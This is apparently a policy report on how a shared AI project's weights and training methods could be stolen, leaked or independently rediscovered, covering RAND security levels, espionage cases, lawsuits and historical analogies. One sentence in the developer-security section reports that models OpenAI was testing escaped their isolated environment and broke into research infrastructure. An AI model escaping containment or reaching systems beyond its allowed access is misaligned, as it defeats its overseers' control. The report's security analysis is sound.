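| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Ways to use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
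| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. At $10 million, such an operation would cost about an eighth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, so a state that thinks it can steal a model has a strong financial reason to do so.

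RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine classes. Four classes concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, eavesdropping on networks and equipment, breaking in physically, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or pressuring staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Good protection against one class doesn't make up for poor protection against another, since a thief needs only one route to the weights.

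Repeated attempts make the defender's task harder. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64 percent. A state can keep trying, and the tools it develops for one target often work on others.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses that nobody has been able to test against the attackers they are meant to stop.

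### How secure the developers are

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says that the company designed the security of its most capable models to stop most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. A second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on staff computers, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. But the company says it hasn't made the investments needed to stop either states with novel attack methods or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

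This level of security is close to RAND's SL3 but falls short of it, because SL3 should also stop a senior researcher from stealing the weights. Anthropic judges in its risk report that most attackers would find it very challenging to steal its weights. That is compatible with the gaps it admits, since most attackers are not states. This is the company's own account, but the admissions are fairly credible because Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

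There is less information about other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The promise takes effect only if the developer's models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The reviewers gave that developer 0 percent for measurable security thresholds because it had set none.

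Internal systems have also failed in practice. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the company's research infrastructure, which OpenAI is now making more secure.

Stopping a determined state from stealing model weights remains an unsolved problem, and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* called protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. The outsiders most likely to steal a shared project's weights are rival states with large intelligence services, which are also the outsiders the project would most want to exclude. A project with today's security should expect that such a state could succeed if it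 made the theft a priority.

### Known leaks

According to RAND, at least one model, and arguably two, leaked while among the most capable of their time. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

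In both leaks, someone who had legitimately received a copy of the weights, or had access to one, passed it on without any hacking, and the developer could not get the weights back. A shared project would run the same risk with every member it gave a copy to, but could avoid it by keeping the weights in one place and letting members send requests to the model.

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found none as of December 2025, and no case appears to have become public since. Thieves have, however, taken documents and training data from AI companies.

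This record is better evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either would likely attract attention. A state would gain most by using the model quietly. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. A successful theft by a state in 2025 could easily still be secret.

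### Whether an owner can recognise a stolen model

Ordinary watermarks don't survive theft, because a thief can run the weights with software that doesn't add them. To survive theft, a watermark has to be in the weights themselves.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, developed one for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The owner uses a secret key to choose a few experts and a list of favoured tokens, and then trains those experts to make the favoured tokens slightly more likely. In one Qwen model, the three marked experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates. A thief who switched off a few at random could not tell whether it had found the right ones, because checking would require the secret list.

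To test a suspicious text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, notes where the marked experts would have been active, and counts the favoured tokens at those points. Suppose half of all tokens are on the list and there are 200 such points. An unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, and would reach 125 less than once in 3,000 times. The real test compares the count with what an unmarked copy of the model would have written, and te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using four sources of unmarked text.

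They tried the method on eight models and allowed it to wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent texts.

| Text from | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The stolen model, unchanged | 92.5% on average |
| The stolen model after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | 60.4–65.5% |
| A conventional model distilled from the stolen one | 79.2–81.1% |

Fine-tuning weakens the mark but does not remove it, and distillation weakens it less. The marked models scored only 0.4 percent lower on benchmarks, but their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 14 percent, so a developer might hesitate to mark its best model. The Qwen model with the 1,020 candidates has 35 billion parameters, and the method may behave differently in a model 80 times as large.

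An error rate of 1 percent is also too high for checking texts at random, because an owner that tested 10,000 innocent texts would wrongly flag about 100. The owner would need to test many texts from the same suspect. That is possible if the thief sells a service or publishes the model, but a government that uses a stolen model internally gives the owner no text to examine. Watermarks can therefore do more to discourage companies from selling stolen models than to discourage states from using them.

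### What stronger security costs

RAND's first two security levels consist mostly of good practice that any technology company should follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to slow work very little, SL3 to bring noticeable restrictions, and the top two levels to change how an organisation operates.

Researchers constantly use weights to fine-tune models and run experiments. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A compromise is to let many researchers use the weights through software that carries out approved operations and never releases the file. At SL4, the developer can no longer trust software alone or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and may have to rearrange its data centres. At SL5, security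 takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a serious fault that had stopped the model.

Security measures are worthwhile if they protect more of the project's lead than it loses through slower research. Suppose a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, and better security cuts the chance of one from 30 to 10 percent a year. This saves an average of 1.6 months of lead each year. If the measures slow research by 10 percent, the project loses 1.2 months of progress a year, which is less than it saves. At 15 percent it loses 1.8 months, and would do better to accept the higher risk of theft. These numbers are only illustrative, but a project with a short lead can accept little delay for the sake of security.

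A project run by states has some advantages over a private company in protecting model weights. Governments already vet staff for secret work and run secure buildings, and their intelligence agencies know how rival agencies operate. A company would probably need government help to reach SL5, so a coalition could get there sooner, provided all its members accepted the same security rules.

Restricting access to weights also hinders researchers less than restricting access to methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more when an organisation tries to protect what its researchers know. A researcher can run experiments on a model without having a copy of the weights, but can't improve a training method without knowing what it is.

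## Methods and data taken by spies, hackers and departing staff

Unlike a stolen weight file, a stolen method can help with every model an outsider builds afterwards, and it is much harder to guard. A method described in 200 characters is 14 billion times smaller than a 2.8-terabyte weight file, so limits on outgoing data can't stop it. A researcher who remembers the method doesn't need to copy anything.

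### What fits in a sentence and what takes practice

Toner counts a model's design, the sequence of training steps, new research ideas and practical know-how as algorithmic secrets. Some of these leak much more easily than others.

| Knowledge | Example | What it takes to move it |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Rate each attempt at a question against the other attempts | One person, or one message |
| A written recipe | The order of training stages and the settings for each | Documents or code, or someone who worked on it |
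| A practical skill | Noticing early that a training run is going wrong | Someone who has done it, and time with new colleagues |
| The ability to run a whole project | Keeping thousands of chips working on one model for months | A group of specialists |

The formula DeepSeek used to rate R1-Zero's attempts fits on one line. But DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning on smaller models produced no real improvement, and someone who had only the formula might spend months repeating them. A departing researcher can pass on which experiments failed as easily as which worked.

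Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people can't fully write down. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. Scientific journals had described the design, yet no laboratory got a laser working from written accounts alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

Training a frontier model probably takes a lot of tacit knowledge too, since few people have done it and each attempt is expensive. One recruit can bring ideas and personal skills, but the ability to run the whole process is more likely to move with a group. In 2021 several senior OpenAI staff, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, left together to found Anthropic, which released a competing model two years later.

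### What thieves have taken

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. NDTV, citing a New York Times report, says the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Strong protection for the weights would not have prevented this theft, because researchers had written the secrets down in the forum.

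OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the newspaper reported it in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government. Since a leading company kept this breach from the public for 15 months, companies have probably detected others that they haven't disclosed.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding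 discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and in October the State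 Department sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

The theft seems to have revealed Google's weaknesses more than it advanced Chinese AI. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept it up for about a year. Designs for chips and data centres are of limited use without a factory or a large supply of chips. According to the Department of Justice, Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He would have needed experienced engineers as well as the files to do so.

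Training data can leak from a supplier without anyone breaking into a frontier developer. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. The code collected login details from companies that installed the tool. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

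At the end of March 2026, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the gang allegedly offered the data for $1 million to any number of buyers, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A developer that lacked such data could therefore have saved a great deal of money by buying the files, if they contained much of it.

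Toner told the Senate that much of the stolen material could probably be used for training, but Kannegieter says nobody outside knows how much of it was finished training data and how much was personal records. The size of the alleged haul is little help in working this out, because it included recorded interviews, and video files are large. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so six minutes of video from each of 40,000 people would fill all four terabytes.

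The breach may also have exposed methods, because a developer's instructions to Mercor show which skills the developer wants to improve and how. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A shared project would face the same danger from every outside supplier, and a breach at one supplier could expose the secrets of all its customers.

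### Lawsuits over departing engineers

Companies increasingly sue over trade secrets when engineers leave for a rival. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say this is because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual-property law protects AI technology only weakly. So far, courts have been more willing to act against people who copy files than against companies that hire people who know about a rival's technology.

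Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

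xAI tried again, and in June Lin dismissed the case for good. She ruled that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI got the engineer Xuechen Li to reveal anything confidential about xAI's Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so (ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Li's own position was worse. In February xAI was suing Li separately and the FBI was investigating, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*.

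Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is still open. Apple says one former employee kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more had kept or used its information. OpenAI countersued in November, claiming that a former employee took dozens of OpenAI documents and presented the company's plans to senior Apple staff, according to *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026). Apple denies this. The dispute concerns consumer devices, so it reveals little about leaks of training methods, but all the specific allegations involve files, which leave evidence, unlike most conversations with a new colleague.

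### What moves when staff change jobs lawfully

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, even though most steal nothing. The usual legal way to slow this is a non-compete agreement, which bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. Hines notes that such agreements are largely unenforceable in California, where many AI companies are headquartered.

In 1985 Michigan changed its law and, apparently by accident, made non-competes enforceable, creating a natural experiment. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan with those in states that still banned the agreements. Michigan's inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, and the drop was larger among specialists in narrow technical fields. Frontier AI researchers are specialists of this kind,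 so non-competes might have a larger effect on them than on most inventors.

*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that enforceable non-competes encouraged inventors to move to states that didn't enforce them, especially inventors whose patents had the most influence. A coalition that restricted job changes could lose some of its best researchers to places with looser rules.

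*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) used patent citations to measure how often companies built on the earlier inventions of people they hired. After the hire, companies used those inventions about three times as much as they otherwise would have. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, and their share fell surprisingly slowly over the years. Hiring someone therefore does transfer knowledge to the company, but much of it stays with that person. Patents cover only what companies chose to publish, so the study can't show how fast secrets spread.

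AI researchers mostly move to the companies with the most money and chips. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that their pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

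These figures suggest that the frontier companies gain more from migration than they lose. But one person who goes home can take a secret that thousands of people know, so a few returnees may be enough to spread ideas, though they transfer much less know-how. Chinese developers also don't depend on people returning from abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers it could trace had never studied or worked outside China.

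Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Even a company that learned a method on the day of a model's release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the leaders kept improving theirs. The leaders can also learn from what Chinese developers publish. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so leaks haven't freed them from doing research. This last point is weaker, because the companies might spend even more on experiments if nothing leaked.

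### How much time atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-studied case of a state stealing the methods behind a strategic technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb's design. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently supplied information too. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

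Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme range from about one year to about three. A committee of the US Congress concluded in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that the spies had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The Soviet bomb actually came four years after the American one. On these estimates, the lag would have been five to seven years without the spies, so espionage cut it by 20 to 43 percent.

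The estimates differ mainly because historians disagree about what held the programme back. A bomb needs plutonium as well as a design, and the first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium started up only in 1948. If Soviet physicists could have finished their own design while they waited for plutonium, the stolen one saved little time. They tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, in 1951. But the spies also supplied information about reactors and materials, which may have saved time on the slowest part of the work. Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements because they couldn't be sure the intelligence was genuine, which reduced the time saved.

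Physical supplies mattered about as much as secrets to the Soviet atomic bomb programme. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly said this saved about a year.

Britain's experience also shows the limits of know-how. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the British bomb project. They had gained firsthand knowledge that no stolen document could have given them. Yet after Congress ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, which had put far more people and money into the effort.

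Chips play a similar role in AI to plutonium in bomb-making, so methods should help an outsider least when it is short of chips. But a more efficient training method reduces the number of chips needed, whereas a bomb design did much less to reduce the need for plutonium. Later American improvements also didn't make the Soviet bomb useless, while an AI developer that steals this year's methods has to find or steal next year's to keep up.

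### What personnel restrictions cost

A project can protect its methods by letting fewer people know them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance a year of passing it on, deliberately or not. The chance of a leak within a year is then 18 percent if 20 people know the secret and 87 percent if 200 do. Dividing staff into compartments, so that each group learns only what its own work requires, can therefore make a leak much less likely.

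Separating research into compartments slows it down, because a team that can't see another team's results may repeat the other team's failed experiments or miss a useful combination of ideas. The Manhattan Project had this problem. General Leslie Groves, its military head, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded him to allow regular meetings at which scientists from different groups discussed the whole design. The meetings probably sped up the work, but they also let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn more than his own job required. Compartments make most sense for a few methods that give a large advantage and that most staff don't need to know in detail.

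Vetting looks for people likely to leak. It could have caught Ding, who was running a company in China while working for Google. It failed with Fuchs, whom British security cleared despite reports of his Communist past. An honest employee who later takes a better-paid job elsewhere would pass any vetting.

For those employees, a paid break between jobs may work better. Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. If a rival would need a year to discover a method by itself, a researcher who waits six months before joining saves it six months instead of a year. But the project has to pay people for not working, and the American evidence suggests that some of the best would avoid such contracts.

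Classifying a method as a state secret is the strongest measure, because a government can punish disclosure much more severely than a company can. Ding's restitution came to about half a year's pay for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, although he also faces prison. But many researchers value publishing, which classified work doesn't allow, and the work usually requires a security clearance, which excludes most foreigners.

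The United States would lose many of its best researchers that way. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those researchers have since become American citizens, but a broad ban would still exclude much of the workforce, and some of those excluded would go to work for rivals. After American officials withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance in 1950 and held him for five years, he went to China and led its missile programme.

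Suspicion alone can drive scientists to leave and take their skills with them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. Many were afraid to do research there and had considered leaving, and departures rose. For each spy such a campaign stops, it may send home several scientists who never intended to steal anything.

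A coalition of states could recruit from a wider pool of citizens than any one government, so excluding outsiders would do less harm. Its members would need common rules on vetting, as they would on customer accounts. If researchers from every member worked on the project, a state that left would lose access to the model but keep people who knew how to build one. A member would therefore lose less by leaving if the project had trained its staff well.

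## Independent rediscovery

Even if a project stopped every spy and kept every researcher, outsiders would still work out some of its methods themselves, because they read the same published papers as its staff, use similar chips and want similar results. When the project shows what its model can do, outsiders also learn that those capabilities are achievable.

News that an approach works can be valuable even without any detail. Suppose an outsider gives an approach a 10 percent chance of working. Trying it would cost $10 million and success would be worth $50 million, so the expected payoff is $5 million, less than the cost, and the outsider doesn't try. Then a rival announces a model that could hardly exist unless the approach worked. If the outsider now puts the chance at 80 percent, the expected payoff rises to $40 million and it starts work. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect,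 after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and John Landy broke again 46 days later.

### Why several people find the same thing

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Bell and Gray applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he explained that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are attending to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, when he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of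 Science*).

Merton also noted that a list of multiples leaves out the people who tried and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before one is likely to solve it.

More systematic counts suggest that for most discoveries, nobody else is close to making the same one. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else makes the discovery first on about 2.5 percent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they solve, separate teams worked on the same one in 2.9 percent of cases. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent.

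Important problems attract far more people, though. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone finding an idea is 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years falls to 12 percent. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses large-scale citation data to show that multiple discoveries follow a power law rather than occurring as independent accidents. Most involve few discoverers, and a small number involve many.

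Frontier AI methods count as important problems because many well-funded teams are looking for them. If ten outsiders each had a 10 percent chance a year of finding a particular method, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one found it within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the typical wait would be about eight months. If the first to find it published it, the other nine would have it too.

### Public-key cryptography

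One famous rediscovery happened without any news that a solution existed. In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, and delivering keys safely was a major problem for the British military. *Non-secret encryption* recounts how in 1969 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had an idea for avoiding key delivery. It needed a mathematical function that anyone could compute but only the holder of a special piece of information could easily reverse. Ellis couldn't find one. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson devised another method of sharing keys in 1974.

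GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Ellis's idea in 1976, with a method very like Williamson's. In 1977, less than four years after Cocks's discovery, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same solution, now known as RSA. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery (*Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*).

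GCHQ got little out of those years. Schneier thinks that the agency never understood the significance of what it had. Cocks disagrees in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, saying that the agency seriously considered using his method and correctly concluded that it was too expensive at the time. Either way, the discovery took a few good mathematicians and hardly any equipment, so little could stop outsiders from repeating it once they became interested in the same problem.

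### How quickly AI developers matched one another

The early history of large language models shows how long copying takes when the method is public. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded 23 months after OpenAI's paper, with OPT-175B.

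Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's. Newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, account for part of the difference. Including trial and error, the estimates are $6 million for Meta and $49 million for OpenAI. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

Compute was the main obstacle for developers of models similar to GPT-3, followed by a shortage of engineers with the right experience. DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the engineers, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably its performance would improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its imitators. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered an equally capable model, or the relationship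 between size and performance, about six months later. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

The effort to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, is closer to a true rediscovery. After AlphaFold 2's results became public in late 2020, outsiders knew the outline of its design but not the details. A small academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, and published it about seven months later, on the day DeepMind released its full description. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. RoseTTAFold trained on 64 chips for four weeks, using about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 by Epoch AI's estimate.

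OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several developers had their own within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, but the o1 estimate is speculative because Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute. Distillation could partly explain how quickly DeepSeek produced R1, although Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that Microsoft has since tried to train a reasoning model without any examples from others.

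| Discovery | What outsiders knew | Match | Interval | Compute, original and match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocks's encryption method, 1973 | Nothing | RSA | Under 4 years | Negligible for both |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The published method | OPT-175B | 23 months | $12 million and $1.7 million |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Results and an outline of the design | RoseTTAFold (less accurate) | 7 months | 3 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹ operations |
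| o1, 2024 | Results and a general description | R1 | 4 months | 4 × 10²⁵ (speculative) and 4 × 10²⁴ operations |

GPT-3 took the longest of the three AI models to match even though its method was the best known, which suggests that chips and experience mattered more than the idea. But the intervals start when the public heard about each model, so they understate the original developer's lead. For example, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a company with enough chips and experienced staff needed little more than the announcement to reproduce the method.

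### Telling rediscovery from a leak

Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 show how hard it is to establish where a matching idea came from. The first concerns 3-SAT, the computer science problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

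In late October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation on 27 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October and credits it to an internal Claude model, which wrote 14 million tokens without human input. Anthropic describes the two results as independent and concurrent.

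This is plausible, since both companies' models had the same literature to draw on. If Anthropic's date is right, the Claude model can't have copied OpenAI's paper, which is dated 25 October, but the date doesn't rule out a rumour that the problem was within reach. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Any competitor could read the methods in these manuscripts and be encouraged to see that AI was solving problems of this kind.

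The origin of the second result is in dispute. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, had been doing closely related, unpublished work. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach, and whether material they had entered into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had contributed to the result.

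Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, had been solved. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. The model reached a solution in about 88 hours, according to The Next Web. OpenAI denies looking at the two mathematicians' data, but initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

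There is also a common source, as Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the AI used. Altman says that OpenAI's approach and the two mathematicians' appear to be different, which counts somewhat against copying. OpenAI says the rumour prompted the whole effort, but it is still unclear whether anything more specific reached the company.

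A shared AI model can also lead separate teams to the same result. In July, a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers separately proved the same cryptography result, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*). The teams used the model differently, but their discoveries were less independent than if each had worked without it.

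If an outsider matched a coalition's model, members would want to know whether one of them had leaked the method. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance of a leak, and that an outsider would match the model within six months 90 percent of the time with a leak and 50 percent of the time without one. If the outsider does match it, the probability of a leak rises only to 31 percent (0.18/0.58). Members should therefore be slow to punish one another just because an outsider has caught up. Arbitrary details are much better evidence. If the outsider's code contained an odd setting that 90 percent of copiers would keep and 1 percent of independent teams would choose, that alone would raise the probability from 20 to 96 percent. Dated research records would help an honest outsider show that it had found the method itself, but it would have little reason to share them with a rival.

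### Discoveries that are hard to repeat

Methods that need large experiments are among the hardest to rediscover. Epoch AI reports that some methods save more as training runs get larger. A technique might cut training costs by 2 percent in a small test and by 40 percent in a full-sized run. An outsider that could afford only small tests might mistake the 2 percent for chance and drop the idea. The project would discover the larger saving because it had the chips to test the technique at full size.

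GPT-3's history supports this. Cottier is 85 percent confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model like it was built by, or in collaboration with, a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of Cottier's study. But chips get cheaper, so a dozen companies may be able to afford an experiment in a few years that only one can afford now.

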